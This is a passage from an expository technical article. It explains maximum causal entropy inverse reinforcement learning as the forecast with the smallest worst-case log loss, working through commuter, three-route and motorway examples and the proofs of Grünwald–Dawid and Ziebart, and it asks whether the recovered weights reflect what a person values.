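# Maximum causal entropy as minimax prediction of behavior under log loss, and what it implies for inferring values

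## What is a maximum causal entropy model, and what does it predict?

A maximum causal entropy (MCE) model is a statistical model of how a person or machine makes a series of decisions in a partly random world. The modeler supplies averages from past behavior, such as the number of highway miles in a driver's typical trip, and a description of how each action affects what happens next. The model gives a probability for every action in every situation. It also gives a numerical weight for each average, and researchers often read these weights as a description of what the decision-maker wants.

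Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the model in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (December 2010), developed it at length. The journal version is *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013).

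### A driver choosing roads

Two years before the MCE paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues built a forerunner of the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks.

A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose. For a taxi, it is the road segment the car is on, and the Pittsburgh network has more than 300,000 segments. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here a move from one segment to the next at an intersection. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and action. On a road map, a left turn always puts the taxi on the street to the left, but if the model includes traffic or weather, the same action can lead to different states.

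A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be deterministic (always turn left here) or random (turn left here 70% of the time).

*Features* are the quantities the modeler has chosen to count. The taxi model has 22 of them, covering miles driven by type of road, by speed and by number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. Adding up each feature over a trip and averaging over trips gives the *feature expectations* of a policy π:

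μ(π) = E[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here f(sₜ, aₜ) is the list of feature values at step t, and the average runs over the trips that π would produce under the given dynamics. The modeler picks the features by judgment. If drivers care about scenery but the modeler left it out of the features, the model cannot add it.

### Why matching features leaves many policies open

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximizes the expected total of those numbers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They found that this problem has too many solutions, because a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy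 optimal.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found a way around this when the goal is only to perform as well as the expert. Suppose the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·f(s, a), with unknown weights w. The weights are the same on every trip, so they come outside the average, and a policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward, whatever w is. An apprentice who matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, although Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the reward itself.

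That settles how well the apprentice does, but it is much less informative about which actions to expect, as an invented example shows. A commuter leaves home each morning and takes either local roads, which lead straight to work, or the highway. The highway on-ramp is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and she learns which only when she gets there. If it is clear, she drives on to work. If it is jammed, she can stay in the queue or leave by an exit and finish on local roads. The only feature is whether she used local roads at any point, and she did so on 75% of recorded mornings.

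Many policies give an average of exactly 0.75. She could take local roads from the outset on three mornings in four and always sit out a jam, or take them from the outset half the time and always leave a jam. Between these two lies a continuum of policies, including one with a 60% chance of local roads at the outset and a 75% chance of leaving a jam. These policies make very different predictions for a morning when the ramp is jammed.

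Requiring her to act optimally does not help. If the reward depends on this feature alone, a commuter who strictly likes local roads uses them every morning and one who strictly dislikes them never does, so neither matches the 75%. According to Ziebart and colleagues, typically no optimal policy reproduces the observed averages, but many policies with some randomness do.

### Entropy, log loss and information from the future

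The MCE model picks one policy from the continuum by a measure of uncertainty. The measure is easiest to grasp by way of a scoring rule for forecasts. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened:

loss = −log₂ q(what happened)

The worked examples use base-2 logarithms, so losses are in bits. A forecast that gave the event that occurred a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one that gave it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that gave it 0 has an infinite loss.

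The *entropy* of a set of probabilities p is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows p and announces it:

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is even to someone who knows the exact odds. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. For sequences, *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart, 2013) explains log loss as the expected number of bits needed to describe what happened, using a code based on the forecast.

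*Causal entropy* extends this to decisions made one after another. It is the expected sum, over time steps, of the uncertainty about each action given only what had been revealed by then:

H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

The double bar marks the restriction to states up to the present. For the commuter, the causal entropy is the uncertainty of the choice at home, plus the chance of a jam times the uncertainty of the choice made in one.

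| Local roads from the outset | Leaves a jam if she meets one | Mornings using local roads | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | never | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | always | 75% | 1.00 bits |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 1.13 bits |

The model does not condition on later states, because they can reveal earlier actions. If the commuter was on the ramp at 8:10, she must have chosen the highway at 8:00. Under the last policy in the table, conditioning on the full sequence of states removes all uncertainty about her first choice and leaves only 0.16 bits, all from what she does in jams. A forecaster at 8:00 does not have this information. The commuter doesn't either, so the state of the ramp cannot have influenced her decision at home. Earlier methods for labeling sequences assume that all side information is available in advance, which is why Ziebart and colleagues built in the restriction.

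The opposite mistake is to measure the entropy of the entire trip, traffic included. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this quantity is the causal entropy plus the randomness of the dynamics, so maximizing it favors actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In the commuter example, the highway adds an extra bit of randomness because the state of the ramp is a coin toss. Maximizing whole-trip entropy with the same 75% average therefore lowers the predicted share of mornings when the commuter takes local roads from the outset, from 60% to about 55.5%, even though nothing about the commuter has changed.

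On a deterministic road map the two measures give the same answer, so the choice between them did not affect the 2008 taxi model. For random dynamics, that model offered only an approximation, which assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behavior. The 2010 model does not need that assumption.

### The problem and the form of its solution

The MCE problem is then short to write down. Among all policies, find the one that maximizes H(A‖S), subject to

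E[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] = the observed feature averages,

taking the dynamics as known. The idea descends from E. T. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy of 1957, which recommends the least committed distribution that agrees with the known constraints. The case for it that matters most here is a guarantee about prediction, namely that the MCE policy has the smallest worst-case log loss against any behavior with those averages.

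In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues showed that, when the features add up step by step and the next state depends only on the present state and action, the solution has this form:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, made up of the weighted features collected now and the average value of the next state s′. V(s) summarizes all the options in a state in one number. The calculation starts at the final step, where there is no future to add, and works backward. In base 2, powers of 2 replace exp and log₂ replaces the natural logarithm. This divides every weight by about 0.69 and leaves the policy as it was.

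The log-of-a-sum in the middle line acts as a softened maximum. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, the standard procedure for computing an optimal policy. With the soft version, better actions are more likely but not certain, which is called *soft-optimal* behavior. In base 2, an action whose Q is 1 higher than another's is twice as likely, and one whose Q is 3 higher is eight times as likely.

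The fitting algorithm starts with any weights θ. It runs the recursion backward to get a policy, then runs that policy forward through the dynamics to get its feature expectations. It raises a feature's weight if the observed average exceeds the model's, lowers it if the observed average falls short, and repeats. The fitting problem is convex, so standard gradient methods find weights that reproduce the observed averages.

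For the commuter, θ = log₂ 3, or about 1.585. In a jam, leaving has Q = 1.585 and staying has Q = 0, so V = log₂(3 + 1) = 2 and she leaves with probability 3/4. On a clear ramp she has only one option, so V = 0. At home, local roads have Q = 1.585 and the highway has Q = ½·2 + ½·0 = 1, so V = log₂(3 + 2) and she takes local roads with probability 3/5. These probabilities are the last row of the table, and no other policy with the 75% average has higher causal entropy.

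If θ were zero, so that local roads carried no weight, the recursion would still give the highway a probability of 59% at home, rather than an even 50%. This is because the highway may lead to a further choice, and further choices raise causal entropy.

The forecast also depends on what the state includes. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagines ships that reach a channel from the east or the west in equal numbers. Ships from the east always leave to the northeast, and ships from the west always leave to the northwest. A policy based only on a ship's present position can do no better than give the two directions equal odds, even though the ship's origin determines which one it takes. A modeler who wants a better forecast has to include the origin in the state.

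### A forecast and a set of weights

Fitting the model thus yields a forecast and the parameter θ. The forecast is a 60% chance of taking local roads at the start and a 75% chance of leaving in a jam, and tomorrow's drive will provide evidence for or against it. The parameter θ determines the *recovered reward* θ·f(s, a), which here assigns a value of 1.585 to using local roads. We can't tell from any single morning whether that value is right, or even what it would mean for it to be right.

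In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues wanted a utility function that would both predict routes and recommend them. They converted the learned weights for turns and road types into seconds of driving, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each new road segment. The 2010 paper includes a simulated car mechanic whose features are the cost to the owner, the mechanic's own profit and the time taken. Weights on those three features come close to a judgment of character, since they would distinguish a mechanic who saves the customer money from one who is overbooked and in a hurry, and from one who is padding the bill.

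Yet in that same paper Ziebart and colleagues advise reading the model's utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions", a much more modest role. Gleave and Toyer write that we are "(somewhat) justified" in treating θ as reward weights because the recursion resembles ordinary value iteration. The hedge is fair, since θ enters the derivation as multipliers that enforce the matching of averages, and we can compute it without assuming that the agent has a reward function.

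The minimax argument for MCE models concerns log loss, which depends only on the probabilities in the forecast. The commuter's 1.585 could equally reflect a liking for quiet streets or a mistaken belief that the ramp is jammed nine mornings in ten. The forecast and its guarantee would be the same in either case. Does the argument for using the forecast also give any reason to interpret θ as a record of what she values?

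## Why does the highest-entropy forecast have the smallest worst-case log loss?

The minimax guarantee is older than the MCE model. It was originally about forecasting a single outcome, where no new information arrives partway and causal entropy is the same as entropy. Grünwald and Dawid prove it in about a page of *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004), and every step can be shown with an example of three roads.

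A driver takes one of three routes to the same town each day. The inland route has no coast road, the second has 1 km of it and the third has 2 km. A forecaster knows that the driver averages 4/7 km of coast road per trip, but doesn't know how often she takes each route.

Let Γ be the set of all probability distributions with this average. With the routes in order of coast road, every member of Γ has the form

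(3/7 + c, 4/7 − 2c, c)

where c is the probability of the 2 km route and lies between 0 and 2/7. At one end is (3/7, 4/7, 0), a driver who never takes the longest stretch of coast. At the other is (5/7, 0, 2/7), a driver who goes either inland or the full 2 km. The member with the highest entropy is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), halfway between them. As a forecast, it has a log loss of 0.807 bits if she goes inland, 1.807 bits if she takes the 1 km route and 2.807 bits if she takes the 2 km route.

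### A game against Nature

Grünwald and Dawid treat forecasting as a game with two players. The forecaster announces probabilities q. Nature, the statistician's name for whatever process produces the outcome, picks a distribution p from Γ. The forecaster then pays the expected log loss

L(p, q) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ q(x)

and the forecaster plans for the p in Γ that makes this largest. Nature has to stay inside Γ, but the forecaster may announce any probabilities at all, including ones whose average is not 4/7 km.

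It seems as though the order of play should matter. Suppose the forecaster sees p before announcing anything. The best reply is to announce p itself, at a cost of H(p), so the costliest choice for Nature is the member of Γ with the highest entropy. Now suppose the forecaster has to commit first. Each forecast q then has a worst case, the largest L(p, q) over Γ, and the robust Bayes forecast is the q whose worst case is smallest. Committing first can't lower the cost, and one might expect it to raise it. The theorem is that it makes no difference:

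max over p in Γ of min over q of L(p, q) = min over q of max over p in Γ of L(p, q)

The distribution p that is hardest to forecast, even for someone who knows it, is also the forecast q with the smallest worst-case log loss for someone who doesn't know p.

### The proof

The proof needs one standard fact, the information inequality: L(p, q) is at least H(p), with equality only when q = p. In other words, no forecast beats the true probabilities on average. This follows from the fact that ln z is never greater than z − 1. Put z = q(x)/p(x) and average over p:

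Σₓ p(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σₓ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

where the sums run over the outcomes that p allows. The left side is minus the gap between L(p, q) and H(p), in natural-log units, so the gap cannot be negative. Statisticians call this gap the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q). It is the extra loss that comes from forecasting q when the truth is p.

Now let m be a member of Γ with the exponential form

m(x) = 2^(θ·f(x) − V), where V = log₂ Σₓ 2^(θ·f(x))

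This is the MCE recursion with a single step, so f and θ are again the features and their weights. For the driver, f is the number of kilometers of coast road and θ is −1, so each extra kilometer halves the probability. Before scaling, the three routes get 1, 1/2 and 1/4. These sum to 7/4, so V is log₂(7/4) ≈ 0.807 and the probabilities are (4/7, 2/7, 1/7).

Take the logarithm of m and change its sign. The loss on outcome x is V − θ·f(x), which for the driver is 0.807 plus the number of kilometers. Its average depends on p only through the average of f, and every p in Γ has the same average, μ. So for every p in Γ,

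L(p, m) = V − θ·μ

For the driver this is 0.807 + 4/7 = 1.379 bits. A forecast whose expected loss is the same under every truth in the set is called an *equalizer*. The loss on any one trip still varies between 0.807 and 2.807 bits, but the forecaster knows the expected loss without knowing anything more about the driver. Since m belongs to Γ, we can set p = m, which shows that this constant expected loss is H(m).

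The other two claims take a line each. For any p in Γ, the information inequality and the equalizer property give

H(p) ≤ L(p, m) = H(m)

so no member of Γ has higher entropy than m. And for any rival forecast q,

worst case of q ≥ L(m, q) ≥ H(m) = worst case of m

The first inequality holds because m is one of the distributions Nature may pick, and the second is the information inequality again. The second inequality is strict unless q = m, so m is the only forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss.

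Grünwald and Dawid point out that the forecaster was free to choose a distribution outside Γ. The best forecast matches the known averages anyway. They also consider m's robustness more fundamental than its having the highest entropy, although most accounts of maximum entropy start with the entropy.

### What a rival forecast gains and loses

A forecaster who suspects that the driver likes either the inland route or the full coast road might announce the probabilities (5/8, 1/8, 1/4). The table compares the expected losses, in bits, of this forecast, the highest-entropy forecast, and equal odds on the three routes.

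| True probabilities | Loss if the forecaster knew them | Forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | Forecast (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) | Forecast (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3/7, 4/7, 0) | 0.985 | 1.379 | 2.005 | 1.585 |
| (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 1.379 | 1.379 | 1.530 | 1.585 |
| (5/7, 0, 2/7) | 0.863 | 1.379 | 1.056 | 1.585 |

If the suspicion is right, the rival forecast has an expected loss of 1.056 bits, much better than the highest-entropy forecast's 1.379, but its loss rises to 2.005 bits if the driver is at the other end of Γ. The expected loss of any fixed forecast changes linearly as p moves from one end of Γ to the other. At the midpoint, which here is m, no forecast can have an expected loss below 1.379 bits. A forecast that does better than 1.379 at one end must therefore do worse at the other.

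Every forecast of the exponential form is an equalizer here, whatever its weight, so a constant loss alone doesn't make a forecast robust Bayes. The constant loss is 1.585 bits at a weight of 0, which gives equal odds, and 1.535 bits at a weight of −2. It is lowest, at 1.379 bits, at a weight of −1, where the forecast's own average is 4/7 km and the forecast belongs to Γ. In this one-step case, fitting an MCE model means finding the weight with the lowest constant loss.

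### Conditions, and what a zero does

Grünwald and Dawid require a general Γ to be closed and convex. Convex means that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Sets defined by mean values are always convex, because mixing two distributions that average 4/7 km gives another that averages 4/7 km.

If the set of possible behaviors is not convex, its highest-entropy member may not minimize the worst-case loss. Suppose the forecaster learns that the driver is one of two colleagues, whose habits are the two ends of Γ, but not which one. The set now has only two members. The one with the higher entropy is (3/7, 4/7, 0), at 0.985 bits. If the other colleague is driving, this forecast has infinite expected log loss, because it gives the 2 km route a probability of zero and she takes that route on two trips in seven. By the straight-line argument above, the forecast with the smallest worst-case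 loss is still (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), even though neither colleague drives that way.

Γ is closed if it contains its boundary. If the forecaster knew only that the average was strictly below 4/7 km, entropies in Γ would come arbitrarily close to 1.379 bits, but no member would reach it, so Γ would have no highest-entropy member. The forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) would still have the smallest worst-case loss, but it would no longer be an equalizer, because its expected log loss is lower for drivers with a lower average.

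The mean values must also be attainable. No mixture of these routes averages 3 km of coast road, so Γ is empty for that average. Only (1, 0, 0) averages exactly 0 km, and no finite weight produces that forecast, because powers of 2 are never zero. As the average falls toward 0, the weight falls without limit, and at 0.01 km it is about −6.7. Grünwald and Dawid give the same example with two outcomes, where the certain forecasts maximize entropy for their averages but lie outside the exponential family.

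The forecast (1, 0, 0) is safe despite its zeros if the average really is 0 km, because then the driver never uses the coast and the loss is always 0. If she takes a coast road even once in a thousand trips, the expected loss is infinite. When the average lies strictly between 0 and 2 km, the robust Bayes forecast has no zeros. For each route, some member of Γ gives it positive probability, so a zero anywhere would make the worst-case expected loss infinite, while equal odds guarantee an expected loss of 1.585.

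The theorem also takes the list of outcomes as given. Suppose the modeler splits the inland route into two variants, north and south of a hill, neither with any coast road. With four outcomes and the same average of 4/7 km, the highest-entropy forecast gives the inland variants 60.1% between them, up from 57.1%. Each forecast minimizes the worst-case loss for its own list of outcomes. The four-outcome forecast does so for a forecaster who must also predict the side of the hill, but if only the three original routes are scored, its worst case is about 1.54 bits instead of 1.379. As *Information Theory for expectation measures* (2025) notes, maximizing entropy on a finite set is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from equal odds on that set, so redrawing the list changes the equal-odds forecast from which divergence is measured.

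### Code lengths and bets

The oldest version of the theorem that Grünwald and Dawid cite is about codes. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, describes an observer who wants to transmit the results of repeated observations with the shortest possible average codeword length. The observer picks a code, and Nature picks a distribution consistent with what the observer knows.

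This is the log loss game because a codeword of length k corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −k, which has a log loss of k bits. Suppose the routes have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword begins another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. This code amounts to the forecast (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and its average length is 1.571 bits if the driver is at the first end of Γ and 1.286 bits if she is at the second. The highest-entropy forecast corresponds to codewords of 0.807, 1.807 and 2.807 bits. No single codeword can have a fractional length, and Topsøe treats such lengths as a convenient idealization, but encoding many trips together can come close in practice. A probability of zero corresponds to an infinitely long codeword, so an observer using that code could never report the outcome.

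Topsøe's theorem covers any convex set whose entropies are bounded, whether or not mean values define it and whether or not it is closed. It also shows that the worst case of any other forecast q is at least H(m) + D(m‖q). For the forecast (5/8, 1/8, 1/4), this lower bound is 1.530 bits, the middle entry in its column, and the actual worst case is higher. Topsøe looked for what he called cost-stable codes, which are equalizers, and found that the search leads to the exponential form. In his closing notes he wrote that he had first worked without knowing some of the basic papers, and that the main novelty seemed to be the game-theoretical point of view. Twenty-five years later, Grünwald and Dawid remarked that it had attracted little attention.

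Gambling is another case where log loss is clearly the right measure, because it determines how fast a bettor's money grows. Suppose a bookmaker pays three times the stake on whichever route the driver takes, and a bettor divides her whole purse among the routes in proportion to her forecast q. If the driver takes route x, her purse is multiplied by 3q(x). Counted in doublings, this growth is log₂ 3 minus the log loss. With the highest-entropy forecast, the expected growth is 1.585 − 1.379 = 0.206 doublings per trip, or about one doubling every five trips, for every driver in Γ. With the rival forecast, it is 0.529 doublings per trip at one end of Γ but −0.420 at the other, where the purse shrinks. A bettor who puts nothing on a route that the driver then takes loses everything.

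### How this differs from counting

An older argument for maximum entropy is based on counting. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) traces it to Ludwig Boltzmann's 1877 work on gases. Seven trips with a total of 4 km of coast road can split among the three routes in three ways. The split 3, 4, 0 can occur in 35 orders, the split 5, 0, 2 in 21, and the split 4, 2, 1 in 105. The last is the highest-entropy member of Γ, and it accounts for 105 of the 161 possible records. As the number of trips grows, a larger share of the possible records lies close to the highest-entropy split.

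Counting gives a probability only if all sequences of routes were equally likely to begin with, and we have no reason to think so for a driver with settled habits. The minimax proof doesn't need that assumption. It shows that the forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) limits the expected loss wherever in Γ the driver's real probabilities lie, but not that those probabilities are near the forecast. The two arguments are still mathematically related. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) proves theorems about how records concentrate and uses them to connect the counting argument with Topsøe's game.

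How much the theorem justifies depends on whether one accepts the minimax game. Grünwald and Dawid take "a philosophically neutral stance", neither advocating nor criticizing maximum entropy or robust Bayes, and describe their aim as mathematical unification. They write that someone who already accepts the minimax standard may take the theorem as a reason to maximize entropy, but that the standard has problems of its own. They add that maximum entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating, the usual rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, and that their generalization to other losses has the same conflict. One of their referees complained that they had not resolved this problem but "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

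## Does the result carry over to decisions made in sequence?

The result carries over as long as the forecaster knows the dynamics and the driver doesn't know in advance where they will take her. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) covers an intermediate case, in which a forecaster sees some data and then predicts a single outcome. The best worst-case prediction comes from the distribution with the highest entropy of the outcome given the data. In a sequence, later data also depend on the choices the forecaster is trying to predict. For example, if Nature picks a driver who likes the motorway, the forecaster will also see more traffic jams.

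### The theorem

Ziebart and colleagues deal with this by separating what Nature controls from what it doesn't. Any distribution over sequences of states and actions is a product of two factors:

P(S, A) = P(A‖S) · P(S‖A)

The first factor, the policy, is the product of the probabilities of each action given the states up to that moment and the earlier actions. The second factor, the dynamics, is the product of the probabilities of each state given the earlier states and actions.

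In Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper, the forecaster picks a policy q(A‖S) and Nature picks a policy p(A‖S). Nature has to choose from Γ, which is now the set of all policies that produce the given feature expectations. The forecaster may choose any policy. Neither player chooses the dynamics, which are the same for both and known to the forecaster. Each action probability, in either policy, may depend on everything revealed so far, including the present state, but on nothing that comes later. The forecaster's expected loss is

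L(p, q) = −Σ p(A‖S) P(S‖A) log₂ q(A‖S)

where the sum runs over all sequences. This is the expected log loss on the first action, plus that on the second, and so on to the end. The theorem is that the MCE policy is the q whose largest L(p, q) over Γ is smallest.

The formula in the 2010 paper has no minus sign. As printed, the forecaster minimizes the expected logarithm of the forecast, and could push it to minus infinity by giving zero probability to something the driver might do. This must be a slip, since the theorem is about minimizing log loss. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) includes the minus sign in the corresponding result for games.

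### A side road and a motorway

Suppose a driver can take a side road, which always delays her by 1 unit, or the motorway. Half the time the motorway is clear, and she has no delay and no further choice to make. Otherwise it is jammed, and she can stay on it, for a delay of 4, or leave it, for a delay of 3. She learns whether the motorway is jammed only when she gets there. Delay is the only feature, and its weight is −1 bit per unit.

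The recursion starts in the jam. Staying has Q = −4 and leaving has Q = −3, so leaving is twice as likely and she stays with probability 1/3. The remaining values are

V(jam) = log₂(1/16 + 1/8) = −2.415

Q(motorway) = ½ · 0 + ½ · (−2.415) = −1.208

V(start) = log₂(2^−1 + 2^−1.208) = −0.100

so she takes the motorway with probability 2^(−1.208 + 0.100) = 0.464. Her average delay is 0.536 · 1 + 0.464 · ½ · 3.333 = 1.309. A forecaster whose records show an average delay of 1.309 would therefore fit a weight of −1.

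Many other drivers have the same average delay. If a driver takes the motorway with probability m and stays in a jam with probability s, her average delay is 1 + m(1 + s)/2, and Γ contains every pair (m, s) for which that delay equals 1.309. These drivers range from one who takes the motorway on 61.9% of mornings and never stays in a jam to one who takes it on 30.9% of mornings and always stays.

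### Why the V terms cancel

The 2010 paper gives no proof of Theorem 3 beyond the remark that it "follows naturally" from Grünwald and Dawid. It does, and the only new step is to show that the MCE policy is an equalizer. Since log₂ π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss on a single action is

−log₂ π(a|s) = V(s) − θ·f(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Add this up over a whole trip and take the average over the trips of some driver p in Γ. The feature terms add up to θ·c, where c stands for the feature expectations that every member of Γ shares. Each step also subtracts the expected V of the next state, and the following step adds the V of the state that actually occurs. These have the same average, because p's trips follow the same dynamics that the forecaster used in the recursion. So they cancel, all the way down the sequence, and only the first V is left:

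L(p, π) = V(start) − θ·c

For the motorway this is −0.100 + 1.309 = 1.209 bits. (If trips start in different states, V(start) is an average over them.)

Gleave and Toyer use the same cancellation to show that matching feature expectations is equivalent to choosing the reward weights that make the recorded behavior most probable. They also allow for discounting, which weights step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The terms still cancel, but the constant quantity is now the discounted log loss, so the guarantee allows larger errors later in a sequence.

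The V terms cancel only on average, and an individual trip can have a higher or lower loss. The table shows the four possible trips, with values in bits.

| Trip | V(start) + delay | Correction for luck | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Motorway, clear | −0.10 | +1.21 | 1.11 |
| Motorway, jammed, leaves | 2.90 | −1.21 | 1.69 |
| Motorway, jammed, stays | 3.90 | −1.21 | 2.69 |

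The correction is V for the state she found minus the expected value of V when she set out. It is positive when the motorway is clear, negative when it is jammed, and zero on average because the two are equally likely.

The driver's policy can also depend on her history. She might lose patience after every jam, or never take the same road three days running. Her memory affects which action she takes, but the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The cancellation therefore still works, and every behavior with feature expectations c, history-dependent or not, gives the forecast the same expected loss.

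The rest of the proof follows the single-choice version, with causal entropy in place of entropy. The information inequality applies at each choice, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than the probabilities with which the driver chooses, whatever has happened before. If she follows the MCE policy, which is in Γ, any forecast that differs from it in a situation that can arise has a higher expected loss, even if that forecast uses the full history.

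As with a single choice, the proof assumes that some finite weight reproduces the averages. In the 2010 paper, this comes from requiring that the averages be attainable and that the modeled policy give every action a nonzero probability. On the motorway, a finite weight exists for any average delay strictly between 1 and 2.

### Other routes to the theorem

Chen and Ziebart prove a version of the theorem with the roles reversed, in which the forecaster knows the control policy and must predict how an unknown system responds to it. They use Lagrangian duality to swap the order of play, which turns the problem into maximizing causal entropy. This fits the 2013 journal version, where Ziebart and colleagues describe the method more generally as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

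*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) sketches a proof that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to swap the order of the minimum and maximum. The proof covers a broader class of losses, which can weight errors more heavily in some states than in others. It works only if Nature's options form a convex set, and whether they do depends on how we mix the behavior of two drivers.

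If we average, state by state, the habits of the two drivers at the extremes of Γ, we get a driver who takes the motorway on 46.4% of mornings and stays in half of her jams. Her average delay is 1.348, which puts her outside Γ. A driver who instead tosses a coin each morning to decide which of the two to imitate still has an average delay of 1.309. She also takes the motorway on 46.4% of mornings, but she stays in only a third of her jams, because the driver who always leaves meets twice as many jams as the driver who always stays.

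So Γ is convex when we describe behavior by the probabilities of whole action sequences, p(A‖S), as Ziebart and colleagues do in 2010, but not when we use separate action probabilities for each state, as Mai and colleagues do. We therefore have to rewrite Mai and colleagues' sketch in terms of sequence probabilities before von Neumann's theorem applies. The cancellation argument avoids this problem because it doesn't involve swapping the order of play.

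*Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (2018) gives a version of the theorem that replaces log loss with the Brier score and entropy with a matching measure of uncertainty. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened.

### Models that weight whole trips

The 2008 taxi model and its relatives assign a probability to each trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions on a trip. When the dynamics are random, this probability is proportional to the chance of the trajectory's random events multiplied by 2^(θ·f), with f totaled over the trip. With a weight of −1, the product is 1/2 for the side road, ½ · 1 = 1/2 for a clear motorway, ½ · 1/8 = 1/16 for a jam that she leaves, and ½ · 1/16 = 1/32 for a jam that she stays in. These sum to 35/32, of which the motorway has 19/32, so the model gives her a probability of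 19/35, or 0.543, of taking the motorway. In a jam, she stays with probability 1/3, as under the MCE policy.

The two recursions differ only in how they average over the possible next states. The MCE recursion averages V, whereas the trajectory-level recursion averages 2^V and then takes the logarithm. Averaging exponentials gives more weight to the best outcomes, so the motorway's Q rises from −1.208 to −0.752.

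The table compares the expected losses of the two forecasts, in bits.

| Driver | Loss if the forecaster knew her policy | MCE forecast | Trajectory-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway 61.9%, never stays in a jam | 0.959 | 1.209 | 1.157 |
| Motorway 46.4%, stays in a third of jams | 1.209 | 1.209 | 1.227 |
| Motorway 30.9%, always stays in a jam | 0.892 | 1.209 | 1.298 |

The trajectory-level forecast does better against the driver who uses the motorway most, but its worst-case loss is 1.298 bits instead of 1.209. It is not an equalizer because the terms in its loss no longer cancel. Each step subtracts log₂ E[2^V(s′)] and the next adds V(s′), whose average is lower. On the motorway the difference is 0.455 bits, so the expected loss across Γ is 1.439 − 0.455m, where m is how often the driver takes the motorway. Nature can therefore raise the loss by choosing a driver who seldom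 takes it.

Adjusting the weight doesn't restore the guarantee. Whatever the weight, a driver who followed the trajectory-level policy would have an average delay of at least 1.36, so none of these policies is the MCE policy for an average of 1.309. Only the MCE policy has a worst case as low as 1.209 bits, so all of these policies have a higher one.

In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues describe the trajectory-level model as though the agent chose the next state and incurred a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. On the motorway, the driver would incur a penalty of 1 bit for making sure the road is clear. Her total penalty for a clear motorway would then be 0 + 1, the same as for the side road, but real drivers can't choose whether the road is clear. Gleave and Toyer add that such a model can make any possible trajectory as likely as you like if its reward is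 high enough, even if it depends on very improbable events.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models in simulated pursuit games with three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent liked or disliked being in the same square as each of the others, and its attempts to move succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. In each of six settings, the researchers trained the models on five runs of 40 steps and tested them on another. They report that the MCE model consistently predicted the agents better. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the trajectory-level model can predict some agents better, as in the first row of the table.

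### Which drivers, and which decisions, the guarantee covers

The theorem doesn't require the driver to be rational. She might take the motorway on 61.9% of mornings because she wrongly believes it hardly ever jams, or because she rolls dice. She might enjoy delays. If her average delay is 1.309, the forecast's expected loss is 1.209 bits in every case.

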